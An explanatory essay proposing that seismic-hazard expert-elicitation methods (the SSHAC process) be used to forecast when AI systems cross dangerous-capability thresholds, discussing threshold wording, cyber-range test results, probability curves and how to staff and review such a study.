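# Forecasting dangerous AI capabilities with the expert elicitation methods of seismic hazard analysis

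## What a seismic hazard study does and why AI forecasters might copy it

Probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA) calculates how often ground shaking at a site will exceed each level of strength. Engineers use it for nuclear power plants, large dams and other structures whose failure would be disastrous. Much of the input is expert judgment. In 1997, the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) set out a formal procedure for handling that judgment, known as the SSHAC process, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes guidance on it. AI forecasters could also use the process to forecast dangerous capabilities, but this is only a proposal so far.

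Large earthquakes are rare in the eastern United States and the records are short, but the owner of a reactor there still has to decide how strong to build it. *Use of Technical Expert Panels* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1998), a journal article by seven members of the committee, reports that scientists do not yet understand even the sources of earthquakes in the region, and that the best-informed experts interpret the same sparse data very differently.

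Anyone forecasting capability thresholds is in a similar position. A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability at which a developer or government says stronger safeguards are needed. Forecasters have no long record of past crossings to extrapolate from. Experts are scarce, and few know both AI development and the fields where the harm would occur, as participants in a risk modeling workshop complained in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026). Safeguards also take time to build, so a developer that waits for the experts to agree may wait too long. Budnitz and his co-authors thought their principles would apply to other fields, including volcanic hazard, flood risk and climate change.

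### From earthquake sources to a hazard curve

An older, deterministic method estimates how hard one chosen earthquake, usually the largest that a nearby source could produce, would shake the site. The National Research Council explained in its 1997 review of the committee's work that this method usually ignores how often such an earthquake occurs. PSHA accounts for every earthquake that could affect the site and how often each occurs.

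The analyst begins by mapping the sources, which may be known faults or broader zones of activity. For each source the analyst then estimates how often earthquakes of each size occur, typically with the Gutenberg–Richter relationship:

log N(m) = a − bm

Here N(m) is the yearly number of earthquakes of magnitude m or more, a sets the overall level of activity, and b sets how quickly the numbers fall as magnitude rises. With b equal to 1, each additional unit of magnitude makes earthquakes ten times rarer. A ground-motion model supplies the other half of the calculation. For an earthquake of magnitude m at distance r, it gives the probability that shaking at the site will exceed some level x. The analyst multiplies and adds:

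λ(x) = Σ ν(m, r) × P(shaking > x, given m and r)

The rate ν(m, r) is the yearly number of earthquakes of magnitude m at distance r. The sum runs over all sources, magnitudes and distances and gives λ(x), the annual frequency of shaking stronger than x at the site. Suppose a fault produces one magnitude-6 earthquake every 500 years, a rate of 0.002 a year, and each has a 10 percent chance of shaking the site harder than 0.15 g (g is the acceleration of gravity). The fault then contributes 0.002 × 0.1 = 0.0002 exceedances a year. Repeating the sum for every level of shaking gives the hazard curve.

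*Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites*, a 1994 NRC report by Sobel, gives real hazard curves for 69 plants. At the Arkansas site, the mean annual frequency of exceeding a peak acceleration of 150 cm/s² (about 0.15 g) was 0.0002, or once in roughly 5,000 years. That is a chance of about 0.8 percent over 40 years of operation. On the same curve, the site would exceed 500 cm/s² about once in 73,000 years.

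Those figures are means over many possible curves. At 150 cm/s² the 15th percentile was 0.000006 a year and the 85th was 0.0003, 50 times higher. The median was less than a third of the mean. Hazard analysts call such percentiles fractiles. In a SSHAC study they come from a logic tree, a diagram of alternative models in which each branch has a weight. A fractile is the value below which a given share of the total weight lies.

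### Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty

The 10 percent in the fault example expresses aleatory variability, the scatter in outcomes that remains even if the model is right. Two earthquakes of the same magnitude at the same distance will not shake a site equally hard. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, such as not knowing which model is right. If a rival ground-motion model puts the chance at 30 percent, the same fault contributes 0.0006 exceedances a year, three times as many. The analyst keeps both answers and gives each a weight. Each model produces its own hazard curve, with aleatory variability built into its shape, and the spread between the curves reflects epistemic uncertainty.

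For example, an AI system might pass a threshold by breaking into a defended company network unaided. It might succeed in three of ten identical attempts, and that variation is aleatory. There is also epistemic uncertainty about whether success against a simulated network carries over to a real one with people defending it, which a good enough test could reduce.

In a forecast, each model of AI progress would yield its own curve of crossing probability, the probability that some system has passed the threshold by a given date. Disagreement among the models would yield a band of curves. A single published number doesn't show this disagreement. "Thirty percent by 2028" might come from a forecaster who trusts one model that gives 30 percent, or from one who puts two-thirds of the weight on a model that gives 5 percent and one-third on a model that gives 80 percent. The second forecaster should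 look for evidence that distinguishes between the two models, and a developer planning safeguards would want to know that the models disagree.

### The Livermore and EPRI studies

The SSHAC process grew out of two studies of earthquake hazard at US nuclear plants. In 1982 the US Geological Survey advised NRC to reconsider whether an earthquake like the one that struck Charleston, South Carolina, in 1886 could happen elsewhere along the eastern seaboard. NRC paid Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to estimate the hazard at all 69 operating plant sites east of the Rocky Mountains. NRC also recommended that the industry do its own study, so a group of utilities funded one by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which covered 56 of the same sites.

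The two organizations handled their experts very differently, according to NRC's 2012 *Practical Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Level 3 and 4 Hazard Studies*. Livermore sent written questionnaires to 11 seismicity experts and five ground-motion experts. These experts did not meet in workshops, and their answers stayed anonymous. EPRI formed six teams, each with a seismologist, a geologist and a geophysicist, gave them all the same database and held workshops. EPRI's own project staff dealt with ground motion.

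Both studies ranked the plants in about the same order of danger. According to Hanks (1997), in *Imperfect science*, their median estimates of the absolute hazard generally agreed, but their means differed by a factor of 100 or more at several sites. Livermore's means were higher. Even the medians agreed only loosely, since the National Research Council plotted three sites and Livermore's median was also well above EPRI's at two of them.

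Means are fragile in this way because when numbers span several orders of magnitude, the largest mostly determines their arithmetic average. If four experts estimate a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year and a fifth estimates 1 in 1,000, the median is 1 in 100,000 but the mean is about 1 in 4,800.

Livermore had such a fifth expert, a member of its ground-motion panel whose assessments fell far outside the range of the other four. Livermore paired every seismicity expert with every ground-motion expert, so this person's models entered 11 of the 55 combinations. NRC called the effect on the mean significant. The US Department of Energy was concerned enough that its 1992 standard compared the results at its Savannah River site with and without this expert.

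The outlier is only part of the explanation. Livermore had asked its seismicity experts for a and b, the intercept and steepness of the Gutenberg–Richter line, with a separate uncertainty for each. The two are linked, because a steeper line fitted to the same earthquake catalog also has a higher intercept. If a calculation lets them vary independently, errors that should cancel can add up, especially at the large magnitudes that threaten a plant. Changing b by 0.1 while holding a fixed changes the estimated rate of magnitude-7 earthquakes by a factor of five.

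In 1992 and 1993 Livermore went back to its experts, interviewed them individually, and asked the seismicity panel for the rate of earthquakes at two specific magnitudes. Their preferred values barely changed, but their uncertainties shrank. Sobel reports that the whole revision cut the mean hazard at 0.2 g by a factor of 5 to 30. The new seismicity inputs alone cut it by a factor of about 5, and the whole panel's new ground-motion inputs cut it by a factor of 1 to 10, depending on the site. At sites where the ground-motion factor was close to 1, a single ground-motion expert is unlikely to have been the main cause of the gap.

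Much of the disagreement came from how Livermore asked its questions. An AI survey that asked separately for a capability's current level and its growth rate could create disagreement in the same way.

The National Research Council wrote that, after the revision, the estimates differed by small factors and agreed satisfactorily. In *Issue 194*, a later review of the hazard estimates, Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff noted that Livermore's figures were still systematically higher at frequencies between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million a year, the range that usually matters most to a plant's seismic risk. Both descriptions can be true, because Livermore's figures can be consistently higher by a small factor.

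### The guidance from 1997 to 2018

NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI set up the committee in 1993, with Robert Budnitz as chairman. Some of the sponsors wanted it to resolve the disagreement between the two studies. The members soon decided that it would be more useful to improve the method for future studies than to judge the old ones, and NRC published their report, *Recommendations for PSHA*, in 1997. They concluded that differences between hazard studies were, as Budnitz and colleagues put it, "commonly due to process rather than technical differences". Most of their advice is therefore about procedure: who plays which role, how experts should interact, and which of four levels of study a problem needs.

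Livermore tried the new procedure on two southeastern plants. At Watts Bar in Tennessee, the estimated peak acceleration at a frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year rose from 0.28 g to 0.45 g, which NRC traced mainly to a newly added source zone in eastern Tennessee. At the other plant, Vogtle, the hazard estimate fell slightly.

The 1997 report was general and focused heavily on the largest type of study. NRC's 2012 guidelines added practical instructions for the two upper levels, based on the projects that had followed the report, including a Swiss study whose sponsor disputed the results. That same year, after the Fukushima accident, NRC asked the operators of all US power reactors for information on their hazards, and the operators used third-level studies to re-evaluate the seismic hazards. NRC's next revision, the 2018 *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies*, added detail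 on the two lower levels, explained when an old study needs updating, and was meant to stand alone as the guide for future studies.

### Center, body and range

A SSHAC study aims to capture "the center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations". The center is the best estimate, the body is the shape of the distribution around it, and the range is the distribution's upper and lower limits. The committee originally asked for the interpretations that the larger informed technical community would hold if it carried out the study itself, and the phrase "technically defensible" came later.

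The change of wording shifts the emphasis from who holds a view to whether the view is defensible. The integration team, the experts who judge all the evidence impartially and take responsibility for the result, must drop any model they cannot defend. NRC warns against keeping a bad model at a token low weight to look inclusive. It also warns that published models may not cover everything that could reasonably be true, in which case the team may have to build new ones.

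Participants in a SSHAC study work from shared data, question the advocates of rival models, and see what their preliminary judgments imply for the hazard before they settle on final ones. This is quite different from a poll, which records what respondents happen to think, and from classical expert elicitation, which NRC describes as assuming that experts arrive ready to answer and that an interviewer need only draw the answers out.

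The experts also don't have to agree about earthquakes. Budnitz and colleagues distinguish four kinds of consensus. Experts might all accept the same model or value, or the same probability distribution. They might instead agree that one distribution fairly represents the combined views of their panel, or the views of the whole scientific community. The committee sought the last kind and thought it might be the easiest to reach, because people who disagree about the science can often agree on how divided their field is.

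Averaging the panel's opinions would not give that picture, because the average depends on who was invited. The same authors recall an expert who was certain that earthquakes of intensity XII, the top of the Modified Mercalli scale, would strike throughout the northeastern United States. On a panel of five, a plain average gives that opinion a fifth of the weight. If the expert concedes that no one else among a hundred seismicity experts would agree, a weight of one in a hundred describes the field better. NRC concedes that no quantitative test can show that a team has got the distribution right, so confidence has to rest on how the study is conducted and on a peer review panel that follows it throughout.

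No AI forecast run under SSHAC rules appears to have been published. The closest is probably *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which cites nuclear practice as a precedent for using expert judgment but adopts a different protocol, IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). IDEA is a variant of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates over several rounds and see anonymized feedback in between. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also used Delphi, with 272 experts from 37 countries estimating how severe the harm from different AI risks might be over five years.

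## Turning a dangerous capability into a question that can be answered

Seismologists forecast something that instruments record, such as whether an accelerometer at the site will register more than 0.15 g. The experts in a hazard study can therefore disagree about faults and ground motion while agreeing on what they are predicting. AI capability thresholds are written into company policies, and people interpret the wording differently. If an integration team asked its experts how likely AI is to be capable of dangerous cyberattacks by 2028, their answers would differ partly because they had different views of AI progress and partly because they had different ideas of what "dangerous" means. The team couldn't separate the two afterwards.

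Someone who knew every fact about the world on the deadline should be able to answer a usable question yes or no without asking what its words mean. To write one, a team would have to specify the capability, the measurement that counts as crossing the threshold, whose models count, what tools, effort and safeguards the test allows, and the deadline.

### Which capability

The main AI companies track AI capabilities in three areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated AI research. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) compared how OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic word their thresholds. The three companies' wordings for cyberattacks have little in common.

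OpenAI sets two levels. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". It reaches Critical if it can develop working exploits for previously unknown flaws, of every severity, in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" given only a high-level goal. Google DeepMind has one level, for a model that offers enough "uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Anthropic once described the danger in its Responsible Scaling Policy but said the exact threshold was unclear. It dropped the category from version 3.0 in February 2026 without having set a threshold.

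OpenAI defines its threshold by what a model can do, while Google DeepMind defines its own by how much extra harm would follow compared with a world without generative AI. As Anterola and colleagues point out, a model could therefore meet OpenAI's High level without meeting Google DeepMind's threshold. An expert who gave one probability for "the cyber threshold" would have to be thinking of one company's definition.

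Careful readers can interpret even a single company's wording differently. One might call a network hardened if its software is current and its configuration sound, while another might insist on people watching it around the clock. "Many" systems could mean five or fifty. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the policies of 12 companies and gave each less than 25 percent for defining how much risk it will tolerate. Thresholds often relied on words like "severe" with no measurable condition. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that disagreement over whether a threshold has been crossed can block coordinated action.

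Biological weapons are harder still to assess. Anterola and colleagues applied the same method to them as to cyberattacks and concluded that there was too little evidence to support any number. Nobody can run the real task as a test. A team could ask its experts how much a model improves novices' performance on harmless laboratory work, but the experts would also have to judge how well that work represents the dangerous kind.

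The wording of a threshold can also change. Anthropic has revised its policy four times since version 3.0, and version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026. Experts asked in 2026 about "Anthropic's threshold" in 2028 might base their forecasts on wording that the company will have removed by then. The question should quote the threshold in full, with the policy's version and date.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

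Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is more quantitative than the cyber thresholds, but people can still disagree about whether the company has crossed it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. The first is for a model to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The second is for the pace of improvement across models to double, so that one year brings two years of progress at the baseline pace. For the doubling to count, it must be plausible that automation, and not just more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of it, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

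The doubling test requires an estimate of how fast Anthropic would have progressed without significant help from AI, which nobody can observe. The company also compares its pace with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. Small differences in method can change the result. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its progress had accelerated by less than a factor of 2, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private figures.

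The largest ambiguity is in the verb, because the doubling counts if Anthropic will "observe or expect" it. On November 10, 2026, the company announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall pace of progress and its expectations for future models, not on anything it had seen in current ones. A day earlier, the system card for its Claude Mythos 5.2 model had said that Anthropic did not think that model met the threshold, but that this assessment was uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since the system card concerns a single model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research. But a person looking for an observed doubling would record the threshold as not yet crossed, while a person following the policy's wording would record it as crossed on or before November 10.

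Expectations should count because the research behind a benchmark trend is already finished by the time the trend bends upward. Anthropic warned investors on October 26 that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened. Commitments of this type usually treat evaluations "as tripwires rather than forecasts", as Mengesha and colleagues put it, which leaves no time to prepare.

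Anthropic's threshold makes a poor target for an elicitation, though, because experts would have to predict when the company will forecast a doubling, rather than when the doubling will happen. Their answers would depend on how far ahead the company looks and how sure it needs to be. In the filing, Anthropic did not state which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. A team would do better to ask when the doubling will be observed on a named index with a fixed baseline, and to ask separately when the company will announce that it has met its threshold.

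OpenAI's Critical level has the same problem. Before releasing its Astra model, OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached Critical. A developer may be unable to rule out a capability well before anyone demonstrates it, so the date OpenAI applies its Critical safeguards and the date a model has Critical capability could be months apart.

### Which measurement counts

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, tests models on simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's hardest range so far, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and, unlike the earlier ranges, no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports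 that two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, without human help.

The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cybersecurity agency, reviewed the design. AISI gave the models only an objective, which was to gain administrative control of the research part of the network.

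| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | solved all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | solved all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

These figures come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The five-hour figure is for a single run, which cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to last much longer.

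This is about as clear a measurement as the field has, but it still needs a pass mark. Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true success rate as low as 78 percent. If the question required a 90 percent success rate, testers would need 29 straight successes to show it at the same confidence. The question should also specify whether a run that never finishes counts as a failure.

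Irregular, a firm that tests models on offensive security tasks, worked with OpenAI on another evaluation, which uses real systems grouped by predicted difficulty. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38 percent), while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15 percent). That looks like a large improvement with most of the challenges still unsolved, whereas on Zero Energy the step from one model to the next looks like clearly crossing a threshold. An expert asked only about "advanced cyber capability" could reasonably have either result in mind.

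AISI concluded that its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the Critical threshold. The evidence for this is fairly strong, because the models worked from only an objective, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. The objection is that Zero Energy may not have been a hardened target. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists AISI's own caveats. The network had automated protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. AISI had turned off some Windows protections because they did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked updates from September 2026 onward. A setup error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

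None of this shows how the models would do against a real company with people defending it. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a June study of earlier models, found that their results varied a lot from run to run and that, when defenses put them under pressure, they left warning signals a security team might have caught. Those models were weaker, so the finding is better evidence that defenders matter than that defenders would stop GPT-6.2 Astra. Real networks also differ from Zero Energy in ways that could help an attacker: they are usually larger, most rely on cloud services, and they have real users and old systems that nobody has cleaned up. AISI thought that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a person steering the model could all improve on its results.

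### Whose model, and under what conditions

When a question covers any developer's model, the probability that at least one crosses the threshold can be much higher than the probability for a single developer. Suppose three developers each have a 30 percent chance of crossing by some date. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one crosses is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent. If they all depend on the same breakthrough, so that either all three cross or none do, it stays at 30 percent. Real developers copy each other's methods and buy similar chips, so the probability is somewhere between these figures, and experts should state explicitly how strongly they think the developers' chances are linked.

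Some users of a forecast will care more about models whose weights anyone can download, since nobody can enforce safeguards on a downloaded copy. In evaluations during 2025, AISI found open-weight models 6 to 10 months behind the frontier. A later comparison found smaller gaps, but AISI cautioned that the comparison did not predict whether open models would match the most recent jumps. If a question includes internal models, an outside tester needs access to them, or only the developer will know the answer.

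The effort a model is allowed can determine whether it completes a task. AISI also estimates a "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete at a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every 4.7 months for cyber tasks, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. That estimate assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the small chunks of text that models process. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, so the same limit would have stopped it about 3 percent of the way through.

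A dollar cap of $200 a run would have changed which model crossed first, because GPT-6.2 Astra's median run would have fit within it and GPT-6 Astra's would not. A dollar cap also buys more computation every year as prices fall. The team could defend either kind of cap, but it has to pick one before the experts start.

A forecast of capability should specify that safeguards are off, because with them on, a more capable model could do worse on a test than its predecessor. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests in a set of tests designed to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI tested the models with their safeguards off, so its results do not describe what members of the public can do. A separate estimate of harm should account for how well the safeguards work in use.

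### By what date

AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, OpenAI launched the model about a week later, and AISI published its results on December 1. For a question with a deadline of November 30, 2026, the answer is yes if the test date counts and no if the publication date does. The model also had the ability before anyone tested it, so testers can establish only that AI crossed the threshold at some point between the last failed test and the first successful one.

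With all the choices made, a question might look like this:

> By December 31, 2028, will a government institute have tested an AI model that gained administrative control of a simulated company network in at least five of ten attempts? The model may come from any developer and need not have been released. The network must be at least as well protected as Zero Energy and defended by a staffed security team. The model must run with safeguards off, no human help and at most 100 million tokens per attempt. Unfinished attempts count as failures. The test must take place by the deadline, and the institute must publish the result within 90 days.

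The sentence is ugly, and its conditions are only an illustration. The experts could still disagree about what "at least as well protected" means, so the team would need to attach a list of controls. The added precision also makes the answer depend partly on whether an institute builds such a range and runs the test, which has nothing to do with AI progress. The team could ask its experts to assume that suitable tests take place every six months, but nobody could score the forecast if those tests weren't run.

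### A single crossing instead of a yearly rate

A hazard curve gives the annual frequency of a recurring event. If shaking above some level occurs at a rate of λ a year, the chance of at least one occurrence in t years is 1 − e^(−λt). The analyst keeps using the same rate after such shaking occurs.

A capability threshold is crossed only once. Let T be the date when that happens. The study's output would then be the cumulative distribution

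F(t) = P(T ≤ t)

which is the crossing probability at each date t. F never falls as t increases, and it can level off below 1 if the experts think that the crossing may never happen. An annual frequency would make no sense here. What does make sense is the chance of a crossing in a given period if none has happened yet. For a period from s to t, that is

P(T ≤ t, given T > s) = (F(t) − F(s)) / (1 − F(s))

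If F is 55 percent at the end of 2027 and 75 percent at the end of 2028, a team that reaches the end of 2027 without a crossing, and has learned nothing else, should put the chance of one during 2028 at 0.20/0.45, or 44 percent.

One such curve covers one threshold. The seismic hazard curve covers every strength of shaking, and an AI study could do something similar by defining a ladder of severity levels and estimating a curve F_k(t) for each level k. The percentages below are invented:

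| Severity level | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Weakly defended simulated network | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2. Hardened simulated network, no security team | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3. Hardened simulated network with a security team | 55 | 75 | 90 |
| 4. A real company's defended network, in an authorized test | 30 | 55 | 80 |
| 5. At least eight of ten such companies | 10 | 30 | 60 |

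Each row is a cumulative distribution over time. Each column is like a hazard curve for one date, since it gives the probability that AI will have reached each level of severity or higher by that date. The first two levels are at 100 percent because models have already completed The Last Ones and Zero Energy, though the figure for Zero Energy assumes that the team accepts the result despite the setup error.

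The percentages in a column must not rise from one level to the next. This always holds for earthquakes, because shaking above 0.5 g is also above 0.15 g. It may not hold for AI, because AISI notes that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, yet easily complete others that people find hard. A model might therefore pass level 4 and fail level 3. The team can avoid the problem by counting a pass at any level as a pass at all lower levels. But it can't give the levels a physical scale. Level 4 is not twice level 2 in the way that 0.3 g is twice 0.15 g, and the steepness of the curve between two levels depends on where the team put them.

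### Capability and harm

A model can cross a capability threshold without an attack following. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, broke into Zero Energy 12 times and harmed nobody. Similarly, strong shaking can leave a reactor undamaged. Seismologists estimate the shaking, and engineers work out separately what it would do to the plant.

Anterola and colleagues give a formula that makes the same separation for cyberattacks. For each route of attack, expected harm per year is

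E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts a year, P the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h the harm from each success. The harm due to AI is the total over all routes with AI, minus the total without it. With invented numbers, suppose that criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 1 percent succeed, and each success costs $2 million. The expected harm is $20 million. If AI raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3 percent, it becomes $90 million, so AI adds $70 million.

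The added harm depends on how the developer releases the model. The paper multiplies the harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 for a model that the public can use through the developer's servers, lower for restricted access, and possibly higher for open weights. If restricted access cut exposure to a tenth, the added harm in the example would fall to $7 million with no change in what the model can do. The paper describes its values for all these quantities as illustrative.

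A forecast for OpenAI's Critical level can cover capability alone, but a forecast for Google DeepMind's threshold must cover more, because "additional expected harm" also depends on how many people attack, how well safeguards work and how much damage each successful attack does. Experts on AI progress are not necessarily the right people to estimate those factors. A team could ask them to forecast when AI will reach the capability, and ask criminologists and security specialists about the rest. If the team asked everyone for a single number instead, it couldn't tell which part they disagreed about.

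## Choosing the size of the study, the people and the workshops

With a precise question written, the sponsor has to decide how large a study to run and whom to invite. Whatever the size, NRC counts it as a SSHAC study only if it has five features:

1. Every participant has a defined role with stated responsibilities.
2. The integration team objectively evaluates all the data, models and methods that could matter, including their gaps.
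3. The team turns that evaluation into models that express both its best estimate and its uncertainty.
4. The documentation justifies the team's judgments in enough detail for an outside reviewer to reproduce the calculation.
5. An independent peer review panel follows the work and sends the sponsor a closure letter at the end.

NRC believes that many, if not most, seismic hazard studies would fail this test, and it rejects the habit of treating any small study as Level 1 by default. An AI forecast would also fail if outsiders first saw it as a finished draft, even if its model were good. Reviewers who find a serious omission that late may have to ask the team to repeat most of the work.

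### The four study levels

| Level | Integration team | Peer reviewers | Contact with outside experts | Workshops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 2 people | at least 2 | little or none | none |
| 2 | 2 or more | 2 or more | individual calls, meetings or emails | optional |
| 3 | 5 or more per team | 4 to 7, ideally 5 | face to face in workshops | 3 |
| 4 | 5 to 10 separate experts per topic, or 4 to 6 small teams | 4 to 7 | face to face in workshops | at least 3 |

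At Level 2 the team telephones or writes to outside experts, records what they say and gets their written agreement that the record is accurate. It also runs a preliminary calculation to find which uncertainties matter most. At Level 3 the outside experts come to workshops, where the team questions them in front of their rivals and the peer review panel. The step from Level 2 to Level 3 adds the most time and money because the sponsor has to sign contracts with many more people, find dates that suit them all and pay for several rounds of calculation. It also brings the largest gain in what NRC calls regulatory assurance, meaning confidence that the team has properly considered the field's knowledge and captured the center, body and range.

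Levels 3 and 4 differ in who builds the logic tree. A Level 3 team debates until all its members can support one tree. In a Level 4 study, each expert or small team builds a separate tree, mostly in private meetings with a facilitator who challenges their reasoning. The facilitator then combines the trees, usually with equal weights. The NRC considers the two levels equally reliable. Every US nuclear plant now has a Level 3 study, partly because Level 4 takes more effort and depends heavily on finding one very good facilitator.

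NRC offers no formula for choosing a level. The sponsor should consider how complex and contentious the technical issues are, how much they affect the result, how dangerous the facility is, how closely regulators and the public are watching, and how much time and money are available. NRC gives one difficult example that resembles AI, a nuclear plant in a country with little regulation, where public scrutiny is intense, technical uncertainty is great and there is hardly any time.

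A forecast that determines when a developer must have costly safeguards ready would justify Level 3. If the developer only wants to know whether to bring forward its next round of tests, Level 2 should be enough. The NRC also allows a middle option, in which a Level 2 team adds one or more workshops. For AI, the most valuable addition would probably be the workshop on rival models, because that is where forecasters disagree most.

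An AI sponsor could also save effort by basing smaller studies on one large study, as seismologists have done. One Level 3 study modeled earthquake sources across the United States east of the Rocky Mountains, so that each plant could start from that model and add local detail. Similarly, one Level 3 study could model general AI progress, and smaller Level 2 studies could apply the result to particular thresholds or developers.

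### Who would do what

A seismic study normally has two integration teams, one for earthquake sources and one for ground motion. For the previous section's example question, about breaking into a network defended by a staffed security team, a team of AI researchers and forecasters could estimate how fast AI is improving, and a team of security specialists could estimate how much ability the break-in requires. The assignments below are a proposal.

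| Role | Duty | Possible choice for an AI study |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | pays, specifies the results it needs, then stays out | a government, or several developers jointly |
| Integration teams | evaluate the evidence, set the weights and answer for the result | academics, independent forecasters and security specialists |
| Resource experts | present data and their limits impartially | laboratory staff, AISI testers, METR staff |
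| Proponent experts | argue for a model and defend it | the authors of rival forecasts |
| Peer review panel | checks the process and the reasoning | senior people in the same fields, and at least one SSHAC veteran |
| Regulator | observes | a government AI office |

The sponsor communicates with the teams and the panel only through a project manager. Each team has a lead, who must remove any member who keeps favoring one side. A hazard analyst runs the calculations, and a database manager makes sure everyone works from the same evidence.

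People can change roles if they announce it. A team member who has published a forecasting model might defend it as a proponent for an afternoon and then go back to judging all the models, including their own. The NRC reports that some scientists who did this pointed out weaknesses in their own models, and a few recommended against using them.

Regulators attend workshops as observers. They don't join the technical debate, but they can ask questions at the end of the day. Attending lets them see how the team reached its judgments, which is hard to reconstruct from a report. AISI would be an awkward observer, because its test results are part of the evidence and one of its future tests might settle whether a forecast was right. It should at least send different staff to observe and to present evidence.

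### Conflicts of interest and confidential data

The people who know most about the pace of AI progress work for the companies that the forecast would affect. They can see unreleased models, training plans and failed experiments. They may also own shares that would fall if a forecast that dangerous capabilities will arrive early led to restrictions, or rise if it impressed investors. People who campaign for a pause in AI development also have a stake in the forecast, though usually not a financial one.

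Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organizations whose futures they predict. Their review for the research organization RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, also describes AI laboratories as best placed to measure how much AI speeds up their own research. The SSHAC roles can accommodate both points, because laboratory staff can serve as resource or proponent experts, who contribute their knowledge without setting any weights.

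NRC asks projects to document conflicts of interest but doesn't automatically disqualify people who have them. It also advises against letting one organization dominate a team. The financial stakes in AI are large enough to justify a stricter rule that bars anyone who works for a developer or owns its shares from sitting on an integration team or the panel. This would exclude some very good candidates, including former employees who have kept their shares.

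Confidential data are harder to deal with, as METR found when it examined Anthropic in 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks at the company with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

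METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026, concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025 it has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause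 the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, which an integration team would need. METR could still disclose the redactions and describe them in general terms.

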